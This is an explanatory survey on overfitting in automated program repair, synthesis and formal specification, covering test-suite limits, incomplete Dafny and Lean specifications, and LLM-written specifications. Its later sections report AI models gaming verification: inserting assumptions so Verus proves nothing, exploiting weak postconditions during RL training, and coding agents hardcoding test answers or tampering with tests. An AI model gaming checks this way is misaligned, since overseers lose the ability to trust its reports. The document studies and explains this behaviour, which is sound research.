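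With a different random seed, GenProg instead added a final line that returns the third number if neither of the others is the median. That patch works for every input. (Smith and colleagues call the program's checks for equal numbers incorrect, but when two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median.) Both patches pass all six KLEE tests, so GenProg returned one rather than the other purely by chance.

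Damage of this kind was most likely in programs that already passed most of the building tests. RSRepair's patches to these programs often broke more held-out tests than they fixed. GenProg's patches overfitted less but did not improve the held-out results much.

Two remedies achieved little. Trimming each GenProg patch to the smallest change that still passed the tests made no significant difference. Smith and colleagues also combined several patches for the same bug into one program that returned the most common output. For GenProg, the combined program was no better than a single patch, apparently because the patches were too alike.

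The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, though not the tests themselves, and they could resubmit as often as they liked. Their final programs often failed held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the tools. But the students were beginners working on programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison may not apply to professional developers.

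### Repair by symbolic reasoning

GenProg's random edits are one possible cause of these failures. *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) tested several repair tools that instead calculate what the faulty code should have done.

Angelix, the most advanced of these tools, first picks an expression that may be faulty and replaces its value with an unknown. It runs a test up to that point, then uses symbolic execution to find which values of the unknown would make the test pass. These values form a small specification for the expression alone. A solver then builds a new expression from available parts, using the component-based method that Jha, Gulwani and colleagues introduced for their distinguishing-input loop. Angelix leaves out that loop's questions and returns the first solution that passes every test.

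Suppose a test requires the expression to equal 1 when x = 1 and y = 2. Both "y − x" and "x" satisfy this. If the faulty code was "x − y", Angelix would choose "y − x", because it selects the expression closest to the original. This rule is a prior that programmers usually write something close to what they meant.

Le, Thung and colleagues ran the tools on a subset of the homework programs and on programming contest entries from a collection called Codeflaws. For the contest entries, they gave the tools the tests that contestants could see and checked the patches against the organisers' private tests. They counted a patch as overfitting if it failed even one held-out test, which is a stricter measure than the share of tests passed.

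| Tool | Overfitting patches, homework | Overfitting patches, contest |
|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 (75%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Angelix with the CVC4 solver | 57 of 71 (80%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |
| Angelix with an enumerative solver | 48 of 59 (81%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
| SemFix, its predecessor | 86 of 99 (87%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |

Unlike standard Angelix, the three alternatives do not favor expressions close to the original. Le, Thung and colleagues suggest this as one reason the CVC4 and enumerative versions did worse. If they are right, Angelix's preference for such expressions prevented a good deal of overfitting in the contest programs, though more than half of its patches for those programs were still wrong.

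Angelix was less sensitive than GenProg to the quality of its tests. On the homework programs, its overfitting rate was 84% with a quarter of the instructor's tests, 75% with all of them, and 73% with the KLEE tests. A quarter of the instructor's tests is only two or three, so these results do not show how often Angelix would overfit with hundreds of tests.

Overfitting persists in repair tools based on language models. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classified the faulty repairs that such models produce and found that 16.38% of them passed every developer-written test.

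### Why generated tests help only in part

A computer can generate thousands of additional test inputs, but each test also needs an expected output. The difficulty of obtaining one is called the oracle problem. Test generators for existing software commonly avoid it by running the current program and recording what it does as the expected result. This helps detect later changes in behaviour, but during a repair the current program is known to be faulty, so the recorded results may be wrong.

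*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an addition function that mistakenly subtracts when its first argument is 10. For the inputs 5 and 5, a test generator records the output 10, which is correct. For 10 and 8 it records 2, so any repair tool that has to satisfy this test must preserve the bug.

A patch can overfit in two ways, and the same patch can do both. An incomplete fix corrects the program on only some of the inputs where it was wrong. A regression breaks the program on inputs where it was right.

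Their method, UnsatGuided, is designed to keep the good generated tests and discard the bad ones. It works with Nopol, a tool that uses a solver to repair the conditions in "if" statements. UnsatGuided adds the generated tests one at a time, reruns Nopol after each, and keeps the new test if Nopol still finds a patch. If Nopol finds none within twice the time it originally needed, UnsatGuided discards the test, on the assumption that it probably contradicts the human-written tests.

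Suppose a function should return x + 1 when x is from 1 to 7, and x − 1 otherwise. A faulty version also returns x − 1 for 5, 6 and 7. A programmer has written four tests, with inputs 0, 1, 7 and 10. From these, Nopol might produce the condition "x > 0 and x < 10", which repairs 5, 6 and 7 but breaks 8 and 9.

- For the input 8, the faulty program returns 7, which is correct. Adding this test rules out Nopol's first patch and can lead it to the right condition, "x > 0 and x < 8".
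- For the input 5, the faulty program returns 4, which is wrong. Nopol can only build a range in this example, and no range includes 1 and 7 but excludes 5. It finds no patch, so UnsatGuided discards the test.

The method fails if the programmer tested 0, 1, 6 and 8 instead. Nopol might then produce "x > 0 and x < 7", which leaves 7 unrepaired. The generator records the faulty output for 7 as a test, and Nopol's patch passes it, so UnsatGuided keeps the test. The test suite was already incomplete, and now it is also wrong, because the correct program fails it.

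Yu and colleagues tried UnsatGuided on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java software. Nopol alone found patches for 42 of them. Generated tests, corrected with the help of the developers' fixed versions, exposed overfitting in 26 of these patches: 19 introduced regressions, 13 were incomplete fixes, and 6 of those were both. Only two of the remaining 16 patches proved correct on reading, so even a large set of generated tests had missed the faults in 14.

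UnsatGuided reduced regressions in 16 of the 19 cases and eliminated them in six. It improved incomplete fixes in two cases and made them worse in two. It turned one wrong patch into a correct one and kept the two already correct patches correct. Yu and colleagues argue that the difference between the two kinds of overfitting is fundamental to this approach. The expected outputs come from the faulty program's behaviour, so they are correct where the program is right but wrong where it is faulty, which is where an incomplete fix needs more tests.

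Researchers have tried other substitutes for the missing oracle. Wu, Feng and colleagues collected the results below, which can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different sets of patches.

| Evidence that a patch is wrong | Wrong patches detected | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and memory errors | 321 of 427 | Can reject a correct patch that triggers an unrelated, older bug |
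| Unexpected changes in how the program executes | 62 of 110 | 0 of 29 generated patches, 16 of 194 developers' patches |
| Outputs that differ from the developer's fixed version | 274 of 381 | 6 false alarms among 257 patches labelled correct |

Checking for crashes requires no expected output because a crash is almost always unwanted. But rejecting bad patches is easier than finding good ones. When researchers added the crash check to SPR, SPR repaired only one more bug correctly. The last method needs the developer's fixed version, which doesn't exist for a new bug, so it can only help evaluate repair tools. Human judgement is not a perfect substitute either. Wu, Feng and colleagues had 35 professional developers assess 189 patches, with five opinions on each, and report that all five agreed on only 118.

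### More expressive languages

GenProg's search space was too small to contain most of the correct patches. Enlarging a search space, however, makes a synthesizer more likely to choose a wrong program that fits the examples. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Overfitting in Synthesis*. They studied counterexample-guided synthesis, in which a verifier checks each program against a complete logical specification. Whenever the verifier rejects a program, the synthesizer adds the counterexample to its examples and tries again. The number of these rounds measures how often the synthesizer chose a program that fitted the examples but was wrong.

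Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting as the number of such wrong programs in a language L, given a set of examples Z and a specification φ:

Ω(L, Z) = the number of programs in L that fit Z but do not satisfy φ

If every program in L₁ is also in L₂, then Ω(L₁, Z) ≤ Ω(L₂, Z), because any wrong program in L₁ that fits the examples is also in L₂.

They tested five synthesizers on 180 problems in six increasingly expressive languages. Each problem was to find a loop invariant, a condition that stays true every time a loop repeats and helps prove the surrounding program correct. The table shows the results for one synthesizer, LoopInvGen, on a short loop with two counters.

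| Language | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Equalities only | No solution | – |
| Also "less than" and "greater than" | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Also addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Also multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Also multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 s |

The first language is too weak to express a solution. After that, each extension leaves the number of rounds unchanged or increases it. LoopInvGen found exactly the same invariant in 57 rounds with the fourth language and 88 with the last. In the additional rounds, it tried complicated formulas that happened to fit the examples, such as one requiring (m − n)(x − y) = 1.

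The slowdown came mainly from searching a larger space, not from overfitting. In 67% of the cases where LoopInvGen took longer with a more expressive language, it needed the same number of rounds, so the extra time went on the search itself. In another 27%, it needed more rounds.

Padhi and colleagues also proved "no free lunch" theorems, which say that in a sufficiently expressive language, every synthesizer of this kind has some problem it cannot solve with a given number of examples. For example, suppose a function takes one of eight inputs and returns yes or no. There are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. If the language can express them all, seven examples still leave two functions that fit, which differ on the eighth input. Whichever one the synthesizer guesses, the user might want the other. If the language can express only one function, the synthesizer needs no examples, but it is useless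 to anyone who wants a different function.

General-purpose languages, which allow lookup tables, are close to the expressive extreme. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe a study by Long and Rinard that shows how expressiveness affects program repair in practice. In the search spaces of two related tools, SPR and Prophet, plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Enlarging the space could reduce the number of bugs repaired correctly, because the tools spent more time searching and often found a wrong patch first.

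As a remedy, Padhi and colleagues run several copies of a synthesizer at once, each with a different language, and accept the first solution. Simple problems then get solved in a small language, and harder ones can still use a large one. This improved all five synthesizers. A second version, which switches between languages within a single search, solved more problems than the winner of a 2018 competition and was five times faster on average.

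These synthesizers can safely accept the first solution only because a verifier has proved it correct. Overfitting slows them down. A repair tool that has only a test suite has no verifier to reject wrong patches that pass the tests, so it returns them.

### How many tests would be enough

Learning theory offers a way to calculate how much a passed test suite proves. Let H be the finite set of programs that an author, human or machine, could have produced. The test suite consists of m inputs drawn independently at random from the distribution of inputs the program will receive in use, with correct outputs supplied by an oracle. A program's error is the probability that it gives a wrong output on an input drawn from the same distribution.

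1. A program whose error is greater than ε passes one random test with probability less than 1 − ε. It passes all m with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H has no more members than its size, written |H|. The probability that at least one program in H has an error above ε and still passes every test is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm).
3. Let δ be the risk of being misled that one is willing to accept. Setting |H| × e^(−εm) = δ and solving for ε gives ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

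So with probability at least 1 − δ, every program in H that passes all m tests satisfies

error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

The bound holds however the author chooses among the programs that pass, even if she has read the tests and is trying to cheat. It does require that she choose a program from H, and that H be fixed before anyone draws the tests. The table shows the bound for δ = 0.05, or 95% confidence.

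| Programs the author could have produced | Error bound after 60 tests | Tests needed for an error of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed before the tests were drawn | 5% | 30 |
| The 1,000 rules from "x > 0" to "x > 999" | 17% | 100 |
| All 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs that are 1,000 bits long | None | About 7,000 |

In the last row, ln|H| is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Dividing their sum, 696, by 60 tests gives an error bound of 11.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 10% takes 696 ÷ 0.1 = 6,960 tests. A thousand bits is only 125 characters, perhaps three short lines of code.

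The top row shows why evaluators hold tests back. If the program is finished before anyone draws the tests, only that program could pass by luck, so 60 passes are good evidence. The same 60 passes prove nothing if the author could have searched every 1,000-bit program for one that passes.

When the bound is uninformative, the program may still be good, but passing the tests is not enough to show it, and any confidence must come from elsewhere. The bound also assumes random tests, and well-chosen tests can be more informative. A user who chooses well needs only two examples to single out one of the thousand rules, whereas the bound requires 100 random tests to reach 10% error. Badly chosen tests are less informative than random ones, as the KLEE tests were for the median.

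A low error rate also does not rule out rare failures. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand has a 94% chance of passing 60 random tests. If it fails when a backup must be restored, its low average error matters little.

### Why one or two examples can be enough

By this calculation FlashFill should not work, since its users give only one or two examples. Yet it often returns the right program.

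A refinement of the bound takes account of the fact that some programs are likelier than others. Give each program P a prior weight Pr(P), with the weights summing to at most 1, and allow it a share δ × Pr(P) of the acceptable risk. The same argument then gives

error(P) ≤ (ln(1/Pr(P)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

A program with a high prior needs fewer tests than one with a low prior. If Pr(P) is 1/2, for instance, 37 tests are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error is at most 10%, however many other programs the language contains. But at that confidence level ln(1/δ) alone is about 3, so with only two examples the bound on the error is above 1 for any prior and gives no guarantee.

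FlashFill succeeds without one. The bound covers every program that a user might conceivably want, including perverse ones. FlashFill needs to do well only on the tasks that spreadsheet users actually bring to it, and on those its prior is usually right. Among the programs that fit the examples, suppose that those with the intended behaviour have a total prior weight W and the wrong ones have a total weight V. The probability that the intended behaviour is the right guess is then

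W / (W + V)

The number of wrong programs does not appear in this formula. If W is 0.05 and ten million wrong programs have a total weight of 0.01, the probability is 0.05 ÷ 0.06, or 83%.

Part of this prior comes from the language. Its designers included only operations that suit text in spreadsheets, so any program that needs other operations has a weight of zero. That is why, in Gulwani and Jain's comparison, even a random choice among the programs that fitted two examples was right more than half the time. The rest of the prior comes from the learned ranker, which was trained on real users' tasks.

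GenProg had more tests than a FlashFill user has examples, but a much worse prior. Its search favoured the patches that were easiest to find, which were usually deletions, and developers seldom fix a bug by deleting a feature. Prophet learned what successful repairs look like from a large collection of human patches, and tried the most promising candidates first. GenProg correctly repaired 2 of 105 defects, and Qi and colleagues report that Prophet correctly repaired 14 of the same 105. Prophet also searched a richer space of patches, so its better prior explains only part of the improvement.

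A learned prior can stop working when the tasks or the candidates change. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe a test of nine methods for recognising correct patches. The test used 1,988 plausible patches from the repair tool PraPR, of which only 83 were correct. The methods that relied on similarity or on learned patterns did worse on these patches than on the ones their designers had used to evaluate them.

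## Formal specifications that are true but incomplete

Unlike a test suite, a proof covers every input, but only for the properties that somebody wrote down. A program can have all of those properties and still be useless.

*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay by the computer scientist Livshits, includes a sample test for a sorting function. A testing library generates random lists, runs the function on each, and checks that no item in the result is larger than the next. A function that always returns the empty list passes every time, because an empty list has no items out of order. The table compares this test with three other checks.

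| Check on the sorting function | Inputs covered | Does "always return the empty list" pass? |
|---|---|---|
| [1,3,2] must give [1,2,3] | One | No |
| On random lists, the output must be ordered | Thousands | Yes |
| Proof that the output is ordered | All | Yes |
| Proof that the output is ordered and is a permutation of the input | All | No |

A single example is enough to rule out the useless function, even though a proof about every possible list is not, unless the proof includes the permutation clause from Gulwani and Jain's sorting exercise, which requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

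### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A formal specification of a function usually consists of a precondition, which the caller must guarantee about the input, and a postcondition, which the function then guarantees about the output. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, give an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The function returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Its specification is:

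- Precondition: the array is not empty.
- Postcondition: the result is at least as large as every number in the array.

The function examines the numbers one at a time in a loop. Dafny cannot run the loop on every possible array, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, which is that the result so far is at least as large as every number examined so far. Dafny proves that this holds before the loop starts and that each pass preserves it, so it still holds when the loop ends and the function has examined the whole array. This proof works for arrays of any length, which no number of tests could cover.

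The proof succeeds, but the specification is incomplete in two ways. It would accept 100 as the largest number in [3,1,4,1,5], because 100 is at least as large as all five numbers. Its precondition also excludes empty arrays, so it guarantees nothing about them, although the function handles them. Such gaps also affect callers, because Dafny relies on the called function's specification and ignores its code. A caller that needs the result to be a number from the array will fail verification even though both functions are correct.

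### Counterexample-guided synthesis

A synthesizer can use a verifier both to search for a program and to check one. Given a specification φ and a language L, counterexample-guided synthesis looks for a program P in L such that φ(x, P(x)) is true for every input x.

1. Start with a small set of inputs, which may be empty.
2. Find a program P in L whose outputs satisfy φ on every input in the set. If there is none, report that L contains no solution.
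3. Ask the verifier for a counterexample, meaning an input on which P violates φ.
4. If the verifier finds one, add it to the set and return to step 2.
5. If the verifier proves that there is none, return P.

Suppose a user wants the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. She specifies that the result must be at least x and at least y. The loop might run as follows, where abs(x) means x without its minus sign.

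| Round | Candidate | Counterexample (x, y) | Result on the counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | (0, 1) | 0, which is less than 1 |
| 2 | y | (1, 0) | 0, which is less than 1 |
| 3 | x + y | (−1, −1) | −2, which is less than −1 |
| 4 | abs(x) + abs(y) | None | – |

The verifier has now proved that the fourth program satisfies the specification for all whole numbers. For 3 and 4, it returns 7.

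The user forgot to require that the result be either x or y. If she adds that clause, the inputs already in the set eliminate the fourth program, which returns 2 for (−1, −1). The synthesizer can then move on to "if x ≥ y, return x; otherwise return y".

The loop guarantees that P belongs to the candidate set of φ. P is certain to be the program the user wants only if φ excludes every unintended program in L. In the distinguishing-input loop of Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, the oracle supplies each output, so a user who acts as the oracle adds information about her intent with every answer. The loop here checks every output against φ without input from the user, so more rounds cannot reveal that φ is missing a clause.

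### Measuring what a specification leaves out

A specification is sound if it accepts all correct behaviour and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. Checking either property directly would require a full account of the user's intent. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) estimates both from a set of tests T, each pairing an input i with a correct output o.

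- φ is sound on T if φ(i, o) is true for every test.
- To measure completeness, replace the correct output in each test with several altered ones. The score is the number of altered outputs that φ rejects, divided by the total number of altered outputs.

This requires no program, so a user can check a specification before anyone has written the code.

Lahiri's main example is a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. Its first clause requires every number in the result to occur in both lists, and its second forbids duplicates in the result. For the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the correct output is [2,3]. The table shows what happens to this output and four altered ones. The two-way version of the first clause requires a number to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

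| Output | GPT-4's one-way version | Two-way version |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2,3,4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| Completeness score | 1/4 | 4/4 |

Both versions are sound on this test. The one-way version rules out numbers that do not belong in the result, but it does not require the result to include the numbers that do.

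The score depends on the choice of altered outputs. Lahiri's own test cases for this problem gave the one-way version 0.6, not 0.25. His script altered lists by dropping a number or inserting a random one, with up to five different alterations per test. Each correct output contained two numbers, so there were only two ways to drop one, and the one-way version accepts both. The other three alterations were presumably insertions, which it would reject, for a score of 3/5, or 0.6. With insertions alone, it would have scored a perfect 1. In his 2026 essay, Lahiri says that the altered outputs should resemble real mistakes made by people and AI systems.

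Some altered outputs are still correct. Both versions accept [3,2], which is a fault only if the user cares about the order. Lahiri treats either order as acceptable, which is one reason he measures the fraction of altered outputs that a specification rejects instead of requiring it to reject every output except one.

He tried the method on a collection of 153 Dafny specifications, most of them written by GPT-4. Human reviewers had labelled each one wrong, weak or strong. His tool could check 64 of them. With a few exceptions, the strong specifications scored above 0.66 and the weak ones below it. The exceptions included at least three specifications that reviewers had labelled strong but that were too weak:

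- The specification for common elements, which accepts an empty list.
- A specification for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It requires only that no difference exceed the result, so any sufficiently large number passes.
- A specification for removing one list's elements from another, which also accepts an empty list.

The soundness check also failed for three specifications labelled strong, because the people who copied the tests from another language had made mistakes, such as giving the cube of 5 as 25. When a specification and a test disagree, one of them is wrong, but a person has to decide which.

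A verifier may also fail to prove something that is true. When Dafny can't prove that an altered output satisfies the specification, Lahiri counts the output as rejected. He considers this reasonable because Dafny has already proved the same formula for the correct output, and only one value has changed. Many of the 89 specifications he could not check failed because his script could not parse them, but some are harder for Dafny to verify. To prove that 97 is prime, for example, Dafny must rule out every smaller number that might divide 97.

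### How well language models write specifications

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) asked models to turn the comments that describe a function into postconditions, which are assertions about its output. GPT-4 wrote a correct postcondition for up to 96% of a set of short Python problems, where "correct" means that the reference program satisfied it on every test. The researchers then measured how many wrong programs the postconditions caught, using programs that language models had written for the same problems. The most common postconditions only checked the type of the result, such as whether it was a list, and caught 14% of the wrong programs on average, while those that equated part of the result with another expression caught 82%.

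The next experiment used 525 bugs from real software in the Defects4J collection. Two models, GPT-4 and the smaller StarChat, wrote postconditions for every function that developers had changed to fix a bug. A postcondition caught a bug if it passed all the tests on the fixed program and failed at least one on the buggy program. The postconditions caught 64 bugs, or about one in eight. That figure combines both models and two kinds of prompt, with ten attempts per function for each combination. The best single combination, GPT-4 with the buggy code in its prompt, caught 47 (9%).

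One of these bugs was in a text-wrapping function that sometimes produced lines longer than the maximum width given in its documentation. Without seeing the code, GPT-4 wrote an assertion that no line exceeds that width. A developer could leave such an assertion in the program to check every later run as well as the test runs.

The developer would first have to know which assertions to trust. In the best setting, a single GPT-4 postcondition was correct only 39% of the time. The researchers could identify the correct ones because they had the fixed programs, which a developer looking for a bug does not have. These results come from 2023 models, and newer ones do considerably better on short functions.

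A small specification language makes the task easier. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) generated parsers for 20 network formats, including TCP and IPv4. A parser is the code that reads an incoming message, and parser bugs are a leading source of security vulnerabilities. 3DGen uses 3D, a language that can describe only message formats. The EverParse compiler turns a 3D description into C code, with a proof that the code is memory-safe and accepts exactly the messages that fit the description.

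GPT-4 agents read the public standard for each format and wrote a description in the 3D language. A solver generated test messages, and Wireshark, a widely used network analyser, served as the oracle by classifying each message as valid or invalid. The agents revised the description until it classified the messages as Wireshark did or they ran out of attempts.

At first the agents succeeded for only 9 of the 20 formats. The other 11 failures came from Wireshark's labels, which the researchers found did not match the standards, mostly because Wireshark accepts messages that the standards forbid. After two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand, the agents had at least one passing description for every format.

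Descriptions that passed the tests could still be wrong. For two formats, the agents' description agreed with Wireshark but lacked a constraint it should have enforced. The researchers discovered this by comparing the agents' descriptions with ones written by experts, and the same comparisons exposed errors in three of the experts' descriptions. One description of the ARP format allowed extra data at the end of a message, and it passed because no test message labelled invalid had extra data there. From that description, EverParse would generate verified code with the same mistake.

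The 3D language is simple enough for a solver to find a message that one description accepts and another rejects, or to prove that there is none. This method applies the search for distinguishing inputs to specifications instead of programs. Eight formats had more than one passing description, and for seven of them at least two descriptions behaved differently.

### Scoring specifications and proofs separately

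A model can fail to produce verified software because it writes a wrong program, a wrong specification, or an invalid proof. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) scores programs, specifications, and proofs separately on 189 tasks in Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs. The best general-purpose model at the time, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, but a valid proof for only 4.9%. (*VERINA* swaps Lahiri's meanings of "sound" and "complete".)

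Proofs have since become much easier for AI systems. *CLEVER* (2025) is a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks. For each task, a model must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then write a program and prove that it satisfies the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed 1 task. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with three newer agents, the best of which completed 59. Most of the remaining failures had little to do with proofs. The paper reports errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's authors accepted all of these findings.

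Most of the errors came from writing the right idea incorrectly in Lean. For example, 15 references used "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Suppose a function must square n, but only has to handle positive numbers. The specification "if n is positive, the result is its square" allows any result when n is 0. But "n is positive and the result is its square" is false when n is 0, so no program can satisfy it for every input. The other errors were in meaning, most often a misinterpretation of the task description (21 references).

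The table separates the agents' ability to prove programs correct from their ability to write the intended specification. A specification counts as defensible if it is a reasonable reading of the task description. The specification columns combine two attempts with different prompts.

| Model behind the agent | Programs proved correct, of 78 sound tasks | Defensible specifications, of 80 with a sound reference | Specifications that matched the reference, of the same 80 | Programs proved to satisfy a flawed reference |
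|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 77 | 61 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72 | 73 | 58 | 33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53 | 63 | 44 | 24 |

The last column shows that a successful proof is weak evidence that the specification is correct. The agents found valid proofs against dozens of flawed reference specifications, most often where the flaw made the reference weaker. Attempting the proofs exposed only about half of the flawed references, while comparing each reference with an independently written specification exposed most of them.

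The two middle columns differ because the task descriptions are ambiguous. Claude wrote a defensible specification for 77 tasks, but its specification matched the reference author's for only 61. The agents themselves judged which specifications were defensible, so 77 may be too high, although the researchers inspected Claude's outputs. Asking Claude to list every reasonable reading raised the number of matches only from 61 to 65. About half of the differences in interpretation concerned inputs at the edge of what the function should handle.

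Comparing two formalizations can expose a misreading only if they are independent. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this with the numerical entry criteria for clinical trials, such as age limits. One model wrote a specification in Dafny, another wrote a program, and Dafny checked whether the two agreed. When both models received the same list of criteria, already extracted from the text, the program passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. When each model read the original text itself, agreement fell to 59.3%, even with the same model in both roles. In 26.4% of cases, the two readings contradicted each other.

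Part of this disagreement probably came from the prompts, since Maji told one model to follow the wording literally and the other to infer what the doctors intended. Still, the near-perfect agreement in the earlier setup was not evidence that either model had understood the text, because both had inherited the same interpretation.

### Proofs that leave out the hard part

An agent under pressure to satisfy a verifier can exploit a weak specification, or it can make the verifier accept something without a proof.

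Verifiers let programmers assume facts without proving them, because a proof about software may depend on hardware or libraries that nobody has verified. According to *TLA-Verus* (2026), a paper on proofs with Verus, a verifier for Rust, such assumptions can make a proof vacuous while Verus still reports no errors. In the extreme case, the programmer assumes a false statement, from which anything can be proved. One example in the paper puts the assumption in a macro, a named piece of code defined elsewhere, so a check of the proof alone would miss it.

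Language models do use such shortcuts. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a model's "proof" for a function that reports whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model copied the postcondition into an assumption at the end of the function, which left Verus with nothing to prove. To prevent this, the researchers list the assumptions before and after the model's edits and reject any new ones.

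Maji found a more debatable shortcut in one case, where the program passed because it called the specification's own formula to compute its answer. If the specification is right, this program is right too. But the experiment required a second, independent reading of the text, which a program that copies the specification can't provide.

Software can detect added assumptions because they appear in the code, but a program that exploits a weak postcondition has a valid proof and breaks no rule. Tan (2026) observed this in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* while training a model to write Dafny programs, with rewards based on the results from Dafny's compiler and verifier. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then found that some of it came from exploiting postconditions too weak to require the intended program, and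 some from tasks whose helper functions gave away part of the solution.

After Tan filtered out such tasks, a new training run reached 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. The two scores come from different tasks, and the remaining tasks were harder, so the drop does not measure how much of the original reward was undeserved. Later runs also penalised the model for changing the specification or adding assumptions. That penalty would not have stopped the model from exploiting the weak postconditions, since it could do so without either change.

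The problem is worse when a model writes the specification. The Dafny postcondition "ensures true" places no restriction on the output, so every program satisfies it. If a model is rewarded only for successful verification, training does not favor anything stronger. Huang and colleagues therefore added a reward similar to Lahiri's completeness score. They ran each program on a range of inputs, altered the outputs, and rewarded specifications that rejected the altered outputs. In their example of four altered outputs for the function that finds the largest number, the weak specification above rejects one, while a version that requires the result to come from the array rejects three.

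On a benchmark unlike its training data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way produced output that verified about 50% more often than that of a model that had only imitated examples, and its completeness score was 26% higher. Both increases are relative. But this method gets its correct outputs by running the existing program, so if the program has a bug, the ideal specification by this measure describes the bug exactly. Yu and colleagues had the same problem when they generated tests from faulty Java programs.

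### Whether a full specification is worth writing

Lahiri calls the translation of informal intent into checkable specifications "intent formalization". His 2026 essay presents it as the main route to reliable AI-written code. Agents produce code faster than people can review it, so people need something shorter to check. Verifiers are mature but need a specification to check code against, and language models can now draft one. The specifications he includes range from individual tests and assertions to logical formulas and complete descriptions in languages such as 3D.

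Livshits objects that a full specification of a messy real-world application is often "significantly harder and longer than writing the application itself". The user would still have to work out exactly what she wants, and would have to express it in mathematical notation. He adds that verified code has to interact with unverified databases, caches and libraries.

The history of 3D supports him. Before 3DGen, engineers at Microsoft spent 18 months writing about 5,000 lines of 3D to specify a set of network formats, even though the language was designed for that purpose. Tan recounts a similar case in pure mathematics, where a team of expert mathematicians needed a month to translate the statement of one theorem into Lean, before proving it.

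The objection is weaker where a short property constrains a long program. A specification for sorting needs two clauses, however complex the algorithm. EverParse's developers proved that if a program writes a message and then parses it, it gets the original message back, a property that takes one line to state regardless of the code's length. Many business applications can't be summarised this way, because their behaviour is a long list of separate decisions that a full specification would have to include.

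Lahiri replies that a specification can be useful without being complete. It can cover only the points where different models would write different programs from the same request, which is how TiCoder chooses its tests. A user who asks for a program to "remove duplicates" could settle the main ambiguity with one example that contains a repeated number. The effort of specifying a program then depends more on how many misreadings are likely than on the program's length. In the CLEVER audit, about half of the differences in interpretation concerned unusual inputs, such as those a description never mentions, which suggests checking such inputs to find some of the likely misreadings.

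Livshits would probably accept much of this, since his essay recommends combining tests on random inputs, stricter types and formal verification for selected parts. Finding the likely misreadings is harder. Lahiri acknowledges that sampling many alternative programs takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code. Sampling also can't reveal a mistake that every program shares, because their behavior won't differ on that point.

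Someone also has to judge the specification, and reading it may not be enough. The reviewers read the common-elements specification, labelled it "strong", and missed the gap. An altered output that the specification accepts is easier for a user to judge. For example, a user who is shown an empty list as the common elements of [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] can reject it without knowing any Dafny, and her rejection shows that the specification is missing a clause.

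## Coding agents that pass the tests they can see

Reward hacking, or scoring well without achieving what the score is meant to measure, also occurs in systems other than coding agents. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In many of them, the system did what the task literally specified but not what its designers wanted. GenProg's deletions and the proofs that exploited weak postconditions fit this description too. For a coding agent, the score usually comes from a test suite.

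An agent can pass a test in three different ways. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates and keeps the first copy of each number, and the visible test is [1,2,3,2,4] → [1,2,3,4].

- **Honest but incomplete work.** The agent writes a general program that passes the test but crashes on an empty list.
- **Code fitted to the tests.** The program checks whether its input is [1,2,3,2,4] and, if so, returns the expected answer.
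- **Tampering.** The agent deletes the test, edits it, or makes the testing software report success whatever happens.

Fitting and tampering are reward hacking in the ordinary sense, but incomplete work is not, even though it can pass the same tests. Reviewers can use different checks to distinguish the three.

| Behaviour | Untouched copy of the visible tests | Held-out tests | What a reader finds |
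|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but incomplete | Passes | Fails some | A general method with a gap |
| Fitted to the tests | Passes | Fails many | Answers or conditions tied to particular tests |
| Tampering | Usually fails | Usually fails | Changed tests, or code that interferes with them |

Held-out tests can show that a program is wrong, but learning why requires reading the code or the record of the agent's actions. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives agents many opportunities to cheat on programming problems, therefore combines held-out tests with human review, judgements by language models and checks for edited test files.

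### Features that work only separately

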